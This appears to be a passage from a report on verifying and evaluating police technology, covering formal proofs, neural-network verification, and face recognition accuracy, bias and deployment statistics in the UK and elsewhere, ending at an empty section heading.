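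### What a formal proof covers

Testing covers only some of a program's possible inputs, but a formal proof can cover all of them. Engineers first write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. They then prove that the code meets it, usually with software that checks every step of the proof.

A rule might require the system to delete, within 24 hours, the template of anyone who raised no alert. The specification might be that the store never contains such a template more than 24 hours old. The engineers first show that this is true when the store is empty. They then show that if it is true before any operation that can change the store, such as adding, copying or restoring a record, or before any tick of the clock, it is still true afterwards. It is therefore always true. A bug that kept a record only if another police force copied it while the deletion program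 was running might go undetected in 10,000 random tests, but it would block the proof because the copying step would fail the check.

Engineers can also prove properties of several other parts of a police system. For access control, the specification might be "no search runs unless the user has a current authorisation for that case." For an audit log, it might be that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Designers often store in each entry a hash, which is a short code computed from the whole of the previous entry. Changing an old entry alters its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An insider could still delete entries from the end of the log unnoticed, unless someone outside the police force held a copy of the latest hash. The proof has to include that condition as an explicit assumption. Engineers can also prove that the program sends an alert if and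 only if the similarity score reaches the threshold, however unreliable the score is.

Littlewood and Strigini had two reservations about proofs. A proof can itself contain an error, although better tools reduce this risk. More seriously, a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ. In the deletion example, the clock could be wrong, or a technician could have copied the whole disk to a backup not covered by the specification. In 1993 they thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it had not yet done so for any. Since then, an Australian team has completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, an operating system core of several thousand lines of code. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved"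 property turned out to be false.

Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proof is manageable only for systems designed with it in mind. A supplier that wanted to be able to prove that its system deletes data would therefore keep the deletion code small and separate from the face matcher.

Nobody can prove the matcher correct in this way, because nobody can write the specification. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, but no formula can define the right answer from their pixels. If one could, the supplier could use it instead of training a network on millions of examples. "Is suspicious" is even harder to specify, because two experienced officers can watch the same man outside a bank and disagree, with no later fact to settle who was right. A programmer can write a rule such as "has stood within ten metres of the door for five minutes" and prove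 that the software applies it, but that proof would not show whether the people it flags are planning a robbery.

### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can still prove narrower things about a trained network, most often that small changes to a particular picture will not change the result. The method is easiest to see in a tiny network whose only input is the brightness x of a single pixel. One of its two units outputs x − 0.5 and the other outputs 0.5 − x, with any negative result replaced by zero. The network adds the two outputs and raises an alert if the total is more than 0.15.

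Suppose the pixel has brightness 0.5 and the engineers want to know whether a change of up to 0.1 either way could cause an alert. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 0.1, so adding the two ranges gives a total of up to 0.2, and the check is inconclusive. But one unit is always zero when the other is active, so they can never both output 0.1. If the verification tool considers brightness below 0.5 and above 0.5 separately, the total never exceeds 0.1 in either case, which proves that no such change can cause an alert.

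A real network has many thousands of units, and each unit that could be either active or zero may double the number of cases. Tools compute tighter ranges so they can split fewer units. By 2025, tools entered in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition, could handle some image networks with millions of parameters, mostly on questions about small changes to given inputs.

For police, a proof of this kind could show that sensor noise or slight tampering won't raise a particular passer-by's score from 0.55 to above the threshold of 0.6. It would not cover her turning her head or putting on glasses, which change far more of the picture. If the system has already confused her with someone on the watchlist, the same method could prove that noise or slight tampering won't correct the error.

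### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

A speed limit looks ideal for a specification, since enforcing it means comparing two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which two of them presented at Stanford in 2013. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), 52 programmers each wrote software to detect speeding and issue mock tickets from the same data. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and that they had two weeks, speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and a file of realistic speed limits.

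The researchers divided the students into three groups. They told one to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. The third group received a spoken briefing and a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

The paper reports that the number of tickets for this one commute ranged from zero to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some of the difference came from tolerance, since many human officers ignore the first few miles per hour over the limit. Much of it came from deciding when one offence ends and the next begins, which an officer with a speed gun rarely has to do. If a car takes a reading every second and its driver spends ten minutes above the limit, a program can issue one ticket or 600. Both are defensible interpretations of a law that only prohibits exceeding the limit. The written specification reduced the variation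 but did not remove it.

The students had no legal training and faced no complaints from drivers, so a commercial supplier would probably take more care. Still, the group working from a lawyer's specification also disagreed with one another. Each program might have been formally proved to match its author's reading of the law, but that proof couldn't show whether the reading was wrong. When the students were asked afterwards whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, they said no, except for one who wanted a secret exemption for herself.

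Real systems contain the same sort of choice. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) note in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Whoever sets that number decides how many drivers pay a fine, whether or not a legislature has discussed it. Robohub reports that the researchers warned against leaving such decisions to outside contractors and wanted a standards body and publicly inspectable code.

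### Why test evidence expires

The discussion so far assumes that the program doesn't change after it is tested. But suppliers update their products, and an update can introduce a new fault while fixing an old one. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad fix can do. The only way they see to regain confidence through testing is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. Each update therefore resets n, the number of failure-free trials in the rule of three, to zero. At 20,000 people a day, a force needs 150 days to collect the 3 million failure-free trials that support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, so a supplier that releases monthly updates will always replace the software before the test is finished.

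Testers can save time by running the old and new versions of a facial recognition system on the same pictures and examining only those where the results differ. But they can't use pictures of past crowds if rules protecting passers-by required the police to delete the faces of everyone who didn't trigger an alert. Instead, testers usually use pictures of consenting volunteers, who may be younger or easier to photograph than the public.

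The software's surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini say that reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that engineers had no method for using a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. A new camera with a different lens gives the matcher different pictures. A new watchlist may be longer, or include the brother of someone who passes the camera every day. In winter, people wear hats and the sun is lower. As people on the list age, they look less like their photographs. Testers call gradual change of this kind drift, and it is easy to miss because nothing breaks on a particular day.

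To notice drift, police need to keep finding out whether the system's outputs were correct. Identity checks during stops show this for some alerts, but when the operator dismisses an alert, the force has only the operator's opinion. Crime predictions are harder to check because police who go to a predicted spot can change the result, either by preventing the crime or by recording one they would otherwise have missed.

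### When nobody keeps the record

Later checks also depend on what the system stores. Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, uses a language model to turn audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had described this as a deliberate choice that spared police and prosecutors extra disclosure work.

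Suppose a report says that the suspect reached for his waistband, and the video does not show it. The officer may have added the sentence, or the software may have invented it and the officer failed to notice. If the department kept the software's first draft, an investigator could tell which within a minute. Without the draft, the officer can blame the software and nobody can disprove it. Auditors also need to compare many drafts with the final reports to estimate how often the software invents details or how often officers correct them, because the signed reports don't include the errors that officers removed.

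The recording usually survives, so an auditor could run it through the product again. But the new draft may differ from the one the officer saw, either because the software has been updated or because language models can give different text for the same input. A better remedy is to store the first draft, the software version and the officer's changes. California now requires police to keep the first draft of an AI-written report for as long as they keep the report itself.

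### Claims that testing can support

A force that accepts these limits can still make useful claims about its system if it states the conditions. It might report that version 4.2 of the software, at a threshold of 0.64, with these cameras in daylight and a watchlist of up to 2,000 people, raised no false alerts on 99,000 different adults who were not on the list. It could then claim, with 95% confidence, a false alert rate below one in 33,000 for crowds like the one it tested. If only 1,980 of those adults were over 70, it could claim only a rate below one in 660 for that age group. The test would not support any claim about children or about version 4.3.

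Once the system is in use, monitoring can show whether the claim still holds. Over a week of 140,000 passers-by, a false alert rate of one in 33,000 produces about four false alerts. If the force paused the system to investigate whenever it counted ten or more in a week, it would do so needlessly in about 1% of weeks. If the rate tripled, the force would have an 82% chance of detecting the change within the first week. Misses need a separate check, such as having thirty volunteers from a special watchlist walk past the camera each week. If the system caught all of them, the force could say that it was missing fewer than about one in ten people like them.

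## Laboratory tests of face recognition algorithms

Laboratory testers know who is in every photograph, so they can count misses as well as false alerts. But they also choose the photographs, which are usually much better than the ones police have.

### How a one-to-many benchmark works

A benchmark of this kind needs two sets of searches. In a mated search, the person in the search picture (the probe) also has a photograph in the gallery, so testers can count hits and misses. In a non-mated search, the person in the probe has no photograph in the gallery, so testers can measure the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

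The UK's National Physical Laboratory has tested four police face recognition products with the same collection of faces. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the laboratory assembled the collection in the summer of 2022. It recruited about 400 volunteers, some from agencies that supply film extras and others from the police cadets. The team took custody-style portraits, phone pictures and casual snapshots of them, and the volunteers added selfies. For the gallery, the Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. People tend to resemble others of their own group, so an uneven gallery would have given some volunteers more potential lookalikes than others.

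Testers count hits and false positives at many thresholds and plot one against the other. Setting a threshold means choosing a point on the resulting trade-off curve. Because each supplier has its own scoring scale, a fair way to compare two products is to measure their misses at the same false positive identification rate (FPIR), not at the same threshold.

### NIST's results on very large galleries

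NIST runs the largest public benchmark, mainly with US police mugshots. In its 2018 report, the best algorithms missed fewer than 0.2% of people when they searched a gallery of 12 million individuals using good portraits. If the software returns its best candidates without applying a threshold, misses rise slowly as the gallery grows. If it applies a fixed threshold, false positives rise roughly as the gallery formula predicts. Errors also depend heavily on image type, and NIST found more with webcam pictures than with mugshots.

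In 2019 NIST compared how 189 algorithms performed across demographic groups. In one-to-one comparisons, many of them falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In searches of US mugshots, Black women tended to have the most false positives, though some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable gap.

NIST tests the versions that suppliers submit, and police may be running older ones. The face recognition software used with the UK's Police National Database dates from 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the supplier has updated it several times since, and that NIST has recorded improvements. A good NIST score for the newest version is therefore little evidence that the one in use is accurate.

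### The algorithm behind the Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory tested the version that police were using, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, in 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the mated searches. In two of those three, the right person came second, and in the third the software could not process the picture.

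The results with a threshold were less reassuring. The last four columns of the table give the FPIR by the ethnicity of the person in the search picture.

| Threshold | Hit rate | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
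| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 produced fewer than one extra correct match per hundred searches for people who were in the database. Among searches for people who were not in it, the share that returned a stranger rose from 2.7% to 32.6%.

The figures newspapers quoted come from the 0.80 row. At that setting, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so Black women account for nearly all of the total for Black people. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

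Some of these estimates are imprecise. The figure for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. The standard error of the figure for White people is as large as the figure itself, because a single volunteer accounts for all the errors. The claim that the software is "140 times worse" for Black people is therefore unreliable. The existence of a large gap is much more certain, since chance alone would produce one like it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests.

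A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then missed some groups more often than others. It found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers. Misses matter because police also use these searches to identify missing people and the dead.

The software's wrong candidates usually belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. The Laboratory estimated each group's share of the wrong candidates if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men made up 27% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and Black women 9%, although they accounted for only 7% and 1% of the arrests. White men made up 29%, up from 4% when the probes were split equally between groups. The Laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. The estimate assumes a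 gallery with equal numbers from each group, which no real custody database has.

The real gallery is also about 100 times larger. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that it holds about 19 million images and that police search it around 25,000 times a month. According to the gallery formula, an FPIR of 2.7% with 180,000 images would become about 94% with 19 million. That is probably too high, because errors are concentrated on a few people. If the database resembles the arrest figures, Black women also make up about 1% of it, compared with a sixth of the test gallery, so the number of lookalikes for a Black woman would increase much less than a hundredfold. The 9.9% and the 0.04% are good evidence that the algorithm's error rate differs between groups, but neither is the error rate of a real police search.

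### A threshold raised and lowered in the same month

After the Laboratory identified the problem in 2024, police raised the database's match threshold, which reduced both false positives and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold again later that month in response to operational feedback from police. This account comes from Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which draws on a later report by the police inspectorate.

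The article doesn't give the thresholds, but the Home Office says that at the setting police use, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the gallery. In the Laboratory's test, the hit rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so police probably used a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large. The Home Office also says the bias appears "in a limited set of circumstances". Those circumstances include searches for people whose photographs police do not hold, and such searches must be common in investigations.

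Officers objected to raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, although this reduced hits by only 1.6 percentage points in the laboratory, probably because their pictures are of lower quality. A face from a shop camera scores lower than a posed portrait even against the right person, so a higher threshold would discard far more correct matches in real cases than in the test. Officers notice when searches that used to produce leads return nothing, but they are less likely to hear from an unrelated person whose face appeared on a candidate list.

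Police could reasonably argue for the lower threshold because it finds more offenders, and a wrong candidate whom an operator rejects comes to little harm. To support that argument properly, they would need to know how many wrong candidates operators reject and how many correct matches the higher threshold had lost in real searches, neither of which the Laboratory's test could measure.

The Laboratory also could not make anyone act on its result. Police still decided what threshold to use, and the findings were not public until December 2025. The deputy commissioner said in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office, which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Telegraph's *Facial recognition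 cameras 'more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people'* (2025) quotes the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners as saying that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". The Home Office replied that a trained operator and an investigator check every potential match, and that police had reissued the guidance. The Laboratory had tested the algorithm without operators, so its results don't show how much of the bias those checks remove.

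### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia for its new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same pictures. The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. No correct match scored below 3,981 and no stranger scored above 3,051, so a threshold of 3,500, for instance, produced no false matches or missed matches for any group.

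Some differences appear outside that range. At a threshold of 2,212, the overall FPIR was 2.0%, with 1.5% for White people, 2.4% for Black people and 3.8% for Black women. This is an improvement on Cognitec, whose errors fell much more heavily on Black women at a similar overall rate. The Laboratory found the remaining differences too small to be statistically significant. At a threshold of 7,727, where the algorithm missed 5% of people overall, it found 90% of Black women and 96% of White men.

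A Home Office spokesman told The Telegraph that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test claims only that some settings show no significant variation. Even a perfect score from 400 people does not rule out false positives in the wider population. By the rule of three, finding no false positives among 60 Black women is compatible with up to 5% of Black women being prone to them. The count of false positives also leaves out a pair of identical twins among the volunteers, whose scores against each other were as high as those of correct matches.

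The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may disappear when the system is in service. The closest stranger will often score higher in a search of 19 million faces than in one of 180,000, and the right person will score lower when the probe image is blurred. The Home Office says that it will monitor the service and that police can change the settings nationally as a matter of operational policy.

### Algorithms for live cameras

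To test live recognition, the volunteers each walked past police cameras about ten times during five real deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The Laboratory saved the video and later ran it against its own watchlist of about 180,000 faces, which gave about 4,000 passes with the volunteers on the list and 4,000 without them. It tested NEC's NeoFace first, then Corsight's Apollo 4 in 2026.

| Product and threshold | Hit rate | FPIR, full test watchlist | Estimated FPIR, smaller watchlist |
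|---|---|---|---|
| NEC, 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | under 0.004% |
| NEC, 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| NEC, 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| Corsight, 63 | 83% | 0.00% | under 0.005% |
| Corsight, 55 | 89% | 0.17% | 0.017% |
| Corsight, 45 | 94% | 1.20% | 0.12% |

The smaller watchlist has 10,000 faces for NEC and 18,000 for Corsight. The Laboratory estimated the rates for these watchlists by scaling down its measured rates in proportion to size, rather than by running them. This shortcut is reasonable when errors are rare.

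Settings other than the threshold also affect accuracy. When Mansfield let NEC's software accept slightly lower-quality face images at a threshold of 0.60, the hit rate rose from 85% to 89% and the FPIR from 0.25% to 0.30%. In Cardiff, the cameras failed on a day when the temperature reached 33°C, and police hurriedly set up a replacement. Its hit rate was markedly lower until the Laboratory reran the video with settings that allowed for smaller faces turned further from the camera.

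Crowding also caused misses. On the busiest day, NEC's software recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. Most of the cadets came that day, which partly explains why the hit rate was lowest for the youngest volunteers.

At a threshold of 0.56, 33 volunteers had at least one false alert from NEC's software. Of these, 22 were Black, eight were Asian and three were White, a statistically significant imbalance. At 0.60, with the looser face settings, seven volunteers had a false alert: four Asian, three Black and none White. Mansfield found that seven was too few to show a significant difference and judged the system equitable at 0.60 and above. But White volunteers made 45% of the passes, so if ethnicity made no difference, the chance that none of the seven would be White is about 1.5%. This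 calculation was made after seeing the data, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the clearer result at 0.56.

Under Mansfield's criteria, a system counts as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a small test is easier to pass than a large one. POST tells Parliament that the 2023 analysis found no difference in performance between population groups, which is a stronger claim than the test can support.

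The National Physical Laboratory also assessed whether a significant difference would matter in practice for Corsight. At a threshold of 50, Black women had an FPIR of 2.67% and White volunteers had no false alerts. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the estimate for Black women is 0.27%, which exceeds the College of Policing's limit of one in 1,000 (0.1%), so the Laboratory considers that setting inequitable. With a watchlist of 1,800, the estimate falls to 0.027%, and the same software passes at the same threshold. Black women would still be more likely than White women to trigger a false alert, but false alerts would be rarer for both.

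### Synthetic faces with blur and poor lighting

Few benchmarks vary picture quality in a controlled way, partly because it's hard to photograph thousands of people under every condition. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, used computer-generated faces instead. They created 50,000 faces, labelled them by race and gender with another program, and drew a gallery of 167 to match the US population. They then searched the gallery with 167 altered pictures, 83 of faces in the gallery and 84 of faces outside it, and repeated this 256 times with new samples. Each search compared one altered picture with all 167 gallery faces, using an open-source system built on ArcFace, a well-known algorithm.

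The researchers varied contrast, brightness, horizontal motion blur, head angle and resolution one at a time. Misses increased as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives mostly decreased and were highest near the original quality, although low contrast and excessive brightness could also produce many of them. A likely reason is that damage to a picture lowers its similarity to everybody, including strangers. The highest miss rates were about 20 times the highest false positive rates.

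Black people, particularly Black women, tended to have more false positives, while White men often had the fewest. As image quality fell, these gaps narrowed but the gaps in misses widened, with Asian and Black women generally faring worst. The paper's discussion says that both kinds of error increase as images degrade, which contradicts its results for false positives.

The drop in false positives with blurry pictures depends on a threshold, which many investigative searches don't use. In those searches, blur pushes the right face down the list and a stranger takes the top place, so the result doesn't show that blurry pictures are safer. The gallery of 167 is also tiny, and the experiment relies on the labelling program having judged race and gender correctly.

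Cuellar and colleagues also argue that, even in the worst conditions, face recognition is much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They list a false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition, compared with 0.1% for fingerprint comparison and about 1% for firearms. But the face recognition rate comes from one-to-one tests on high-quality images, so it does not measure accuracy in searches of a large database or on the degraded images in their own experiment.

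### What benchmarks leave out

The Laboratory's still pictures had about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the team required every face to be in focus. Police pictures come from shop cameras, dashcams, doorbells and social media. To measure error rates on pictures like these, testers would need many old case images in which they knew for certain who each person was. A conviction is not strong enough proof of identity, especially if the software's match helped to bring it about.

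The live tests had the same problem. About 132,000 members of the public passed the cameras during the five deployments, and the Laboratory discarded every alert about them because it could not know which were correct. Its results come only from the volunteers, whom it had asked not to look down at their phones.

The tests also did not include operators. Each wrong candidate adds one false positive to the total, whether an operator would reject that person at a glance or officers would arrest them.

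## Street trials and deployment figures for live facial recognition

When police use live facial recognition in public, nobody knows beforehand which passers-by are on the watchlist. Officers check whether an alert was right by identifying the person, and their force counts and publishes the results. These counts cover millions of passers-by, but they depend on how the police judge and record their own alerts.

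### From Berlin to Croydon

In 2017 and 2018, the German federal police tested live facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station with about 300 volunteers who regularly travelled through it. They reported that the systems recognised volunteers about 80% of the time and wrongly flagged roughly one passer-by in 1,000. The Metropolitan Police's (the Met's) *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments in London between January and mid-October 2026. The deployments scanned about 4.6 million faces in total, and the Met recorded 17 false alerts. At the Berlin rate, that many scans would have produced about 4,600.

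London's early results were poor. The Verge's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week* describes a 2020 deployment at Oxford Circus that produced eight alerts, only one of them correct. By 2024 the police were reporting one false alert per 33,000 people scanned. Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Still Struggles To Recognize Faces*, which draws on a BBC investigation, adds that one in 40 alerts had been false so far that year.

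The Met published its first annual report on the technology in October 2025, covering the year to September 2025. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the report's main figures as 962 arrests and ten false alerts. The force told the campaign group Statewatch that the next report was due around October 2026. In early November, Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* noted that the report had not yet appeared, so the 2026 figures here come from the list of deployments.

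In the table, the false alert rate divides false alerts by everyone scanned. A dash means that the sources give no figure.

| Place and period | Faces scanned | Watchlist | Threshold | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests | False alert rate | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, one day in 2020 | 8,600 | – | – | 8 | 7 | – | 1 in 1,200 | 87.5% |
| London, part of 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 in 33,000 | 2.5% |
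| London, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | over 3 million | – | – | 2,077 | 10 | 962 | about 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
| Croydon fixed cameras, Oct 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | – | – | – | 1 | 173 | 1 in 470,000 | – |
| London, Jan to mid-Oct 2026 | 4,646,590 | 14,874 to 18,800 | 0.64 | 2,878 | 17 | 1,496 | 1 in 273,000 | 0.6% |
| Greater Manchester, Oct 2025 to Aug 2026 | 988,024 | 2,734 to 13,837 | – | 416 | 2 | 112 | 1 in 494,000 | 0.5% |
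| Western Australia, 2026 | over 905,000 | – | – | 209 | 8 | 79 | 1 in 113,000 | 3.8% |
| London railway stations, Feb to July 2026 | over 500,000 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 500,000 | 100% |
| Holyhead ferry port, Nov 2025 to Feb 2026 | 10,264 | 1,942 to 6,535 | 0.64 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the British Transport Police ran 18 deployments at some of the capital's busiest stations, at a cost of more than £320,000. The system raised one alert, which was wrong. Among the table rows with at least one error, the railway trial has the lowest false alert rate but the highest share of alerts that were false.

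Police in Western Australia published an incorrect-alert rate of 0.0009% of faces scanned. That figure is accurate, but 3.8% of their alerts were wrong. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, argues that police should publish both figures, along with the stops that follow and any errors discovered later. Per face scanned, Western Australia had 2.4 times as many false alerts as London in 2026, but the share of its alerts that were false was more than six times as high. The second ratio is larger because correct alerts were rarer in Western Australia, at about one per 4,500 faces compared with one per 1,600 in London.

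Most of the other differences between rows could be chance. London's 2026 rate would have produced between three and four false alerts in Greater Manchester, which recorded two, and two in the Croydon pilot, which recorded one. The eight false alerts in Western Australia are harder to attribute to chance, because London's rate would produce that many in a crowd of the same size only about 2% of the time. Holyhead recorded no false alerts in 10,264 faces, but by the rule of three, that only rules out rates above about one in 3,400.

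The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* gives no total for alerts in the Croydon pilot. The 2026 list has 12 deployments on the same street between January and March, with 161 alerts and 89 arrests. If alerts led to arrests at the same rate throughout the pilot, its 173 arrests came from about 310 alerts, and the one false alert was 0.3% of them. The force also says that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, but it names no comparison area without cameras, so the fall could have had other causes. Statewatch's *England* notes that the police have not released the full evaluation.

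### Why false alerts became rare

The threshold probably matters most. The Met set it at 0.64 for every deployment in 2026. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests of software from NEC, the Met's supplier, raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 cut false positives by more than 90%.

Small watchlists, the usual second explanation, keep errors far below those of a national database search, but they can't explain London's improvement because its watchlists have been growing. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) found that nearly every watchlist was longer than the one before. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the Met to stop using the technology, but the force's own figures also show its watchlists growing, from about 16,800 faces in early January 2026 to about 18,600 in mid-October.

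Better software and pictures account for some of the change. The deployment figures don't show how much is due to them and how much to the threshold, but they allow a rough check on whether 17 false alerts is a believable total. Comparing 4.6 million faces with about 18,000 others takes roughly 83 billion comparisons, which means one false alert per 5 billion. NIST's researchers estimated about the same rate for a good algorithm working on police mugshots. The agreement is partly luck, because NIST and the Met chose their thresholds for different purposes and street pictures are worse than mugshots, but it suggests that the total is not implausibly low.

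The false share has also fallen for a reason unrelated to accuracy. At Oxford Circus in 2020, the cameras raised one correct alert in 8,600 faces. In 2026 the proportion was about five times higher, perhaps because the watchlists were longer and the police chose their locations better. With the 2026 false alert rate and the 2020 proportion of correct alerts, 3% of alerts would have been false instead of 0.6%. (A single correct alert is a shaky basis for any calculation, so the fivefold rise is only a rough figure.)

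Critics who multiplied the early error rates by a city's population wrongly assumed that the rates would not change, although their arithmetic was correct.

### Wanted people who raise no alert

None of these deployment records includes misses, because measuring them requires a test with volunteers on a special watchlist. The threshold that made false alerts rare also causes the software to miss more wanted people. At 0.64, NEC's software recognised 79% of the Laboratory's volunteers. If it did equally well on London's streets in 2026, the 2,861 alerts not counted as false would correspond to about 760 occasions when someone on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. The true figure could be higher, since the volunteers had agreed not to look down at their phones, or lower if the police have newer software or better cameras.

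The railway trial scanned 500,000 faces and produced no correct alerts. At the rate seen on London's streets, it would have produced about 300. The watchlist may have been very short, people may have avoided the cameras, or the system may have failed to recognise wanted people who walked past. The published figures are consistent with all of these explanations, which call for different responses.

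### How the police record doubtful alerts

The Met's list sorts alerts into true and false, and each of these into confirmed and unconfirmed. It doesn't define the terms, but an unconfirmed alert is presumably one where officers never established who the person was. In 2026 there were about 50 unconfirmed true alerts. The column for unconfirmed false alerts is zero for all 295 deployments, so the force recorded uncertain alerts as correct. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) follows the same pattern.

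A further 13 of London's alerts appear in none of the four columns, including all seven from a September deployment in Bromley. If every unconfirmed and unclassified alert were false, the false share for 2026 would be just under 3% instead of 0.6%. Even under this extreme assumption, the main result would hold, since more than 97% of alerts would be correct. But the number of false alerts could be several times what the force reports.

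Some of the mistakes are clerical. The Met gives a false alert rate of 0.00008% for a deployment in Uxbridge, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%. In May 2026, Greater Manchester Police told a member of the public in *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2026) that it had had one false alert in 641,533 faces. Its register shows two by then, one in the city centre in November and another at the Manchester Marathon in April. With so few alerts, leaving one out halves the error rate.

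The Holyhead data come from a UK government release, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026). It twice records an intervention and an arrest or other disposal on 25 February 2026 during a session with no alerts. Officers may have stopped those people for another reason, in which case only one of the three outcomes in the table came from the cameras.

Groups outside the police also get numbers wrong. Statewatch reports 44 arrests in London for the first four months of 2026, but the police list adds up to 505.

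The number of faces is also uncertain, because the Met estimates it and may count someone who passes the camera four times as four faces. For 2025, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports more than three million faces and 12 false alerts, while Biometric Update cites a police figure of 4.2 million faces. The resulting false alert rates, one in 250,000 and one in 350,000, support the same overall conclusion.

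### Stops after correct alerts

An alert counts as true if the person is the one in the watchlist photograph, whether or not the police had reason to arrest them. Of the 2,878 alerts in London in 2026, 52% led to an arrest and about 1,050, or 37%, ended in no action. On one day in Tooting, 15 correct alerts led to two arrests and 12 cases of no action.

Many of these people were probably on the list because of a court order or licence condition. London's watchlists include registered sex offenders and others under restrictions, and officers may check them and let them go if they are complying. Big Brother Watch (2025) criticised the annual report, saying that most people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. The police regard a check that finds someone obeying a court order as part of the cameras' purpose. The no-action figure could also include people whose warrant had expired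 or whom an officer had added by mistake, and nobody outside the force can tell how many. Garbett counted 925 people in 2025 whom officers stopped without taking further action. When she asked whether they could have a written record of the stop, the Mayor replied that police are not required to make one.

The effects of false alerts on the people stopped also vary. Police say the only false alert in the Croydon pilot led to a brief interaction. Near London Bridge in February 2024, officers told Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with a group that protects young people from knife crime, that he was wanted. They asked for his fingerprints and held him for 20 minutes, according to Techdirt, or 30, according to South West Londoner. They then let him go, so his case is consistent with the Met's statement that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false alert.

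The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 of over 1,400 people arrested by then had been charged or cautioned. Nobody has published how many arrests the same officers would have made without the cameras. The Met told Garbett that it does not record the hours officers spend on deployments, and the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live recognition. Arrest rates also vary widely by place. Croydon's fixed cameras led to one arrest per 2,700 faces. In Westminster, the rate in 2025 was about one per 6,800, based on totals in Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. In Essex, it was one per 18,800 across 2024 and 2025, based on Statewatch's figures of 2.2 million faces and 117 arrests.

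### Who the false alerts fall on

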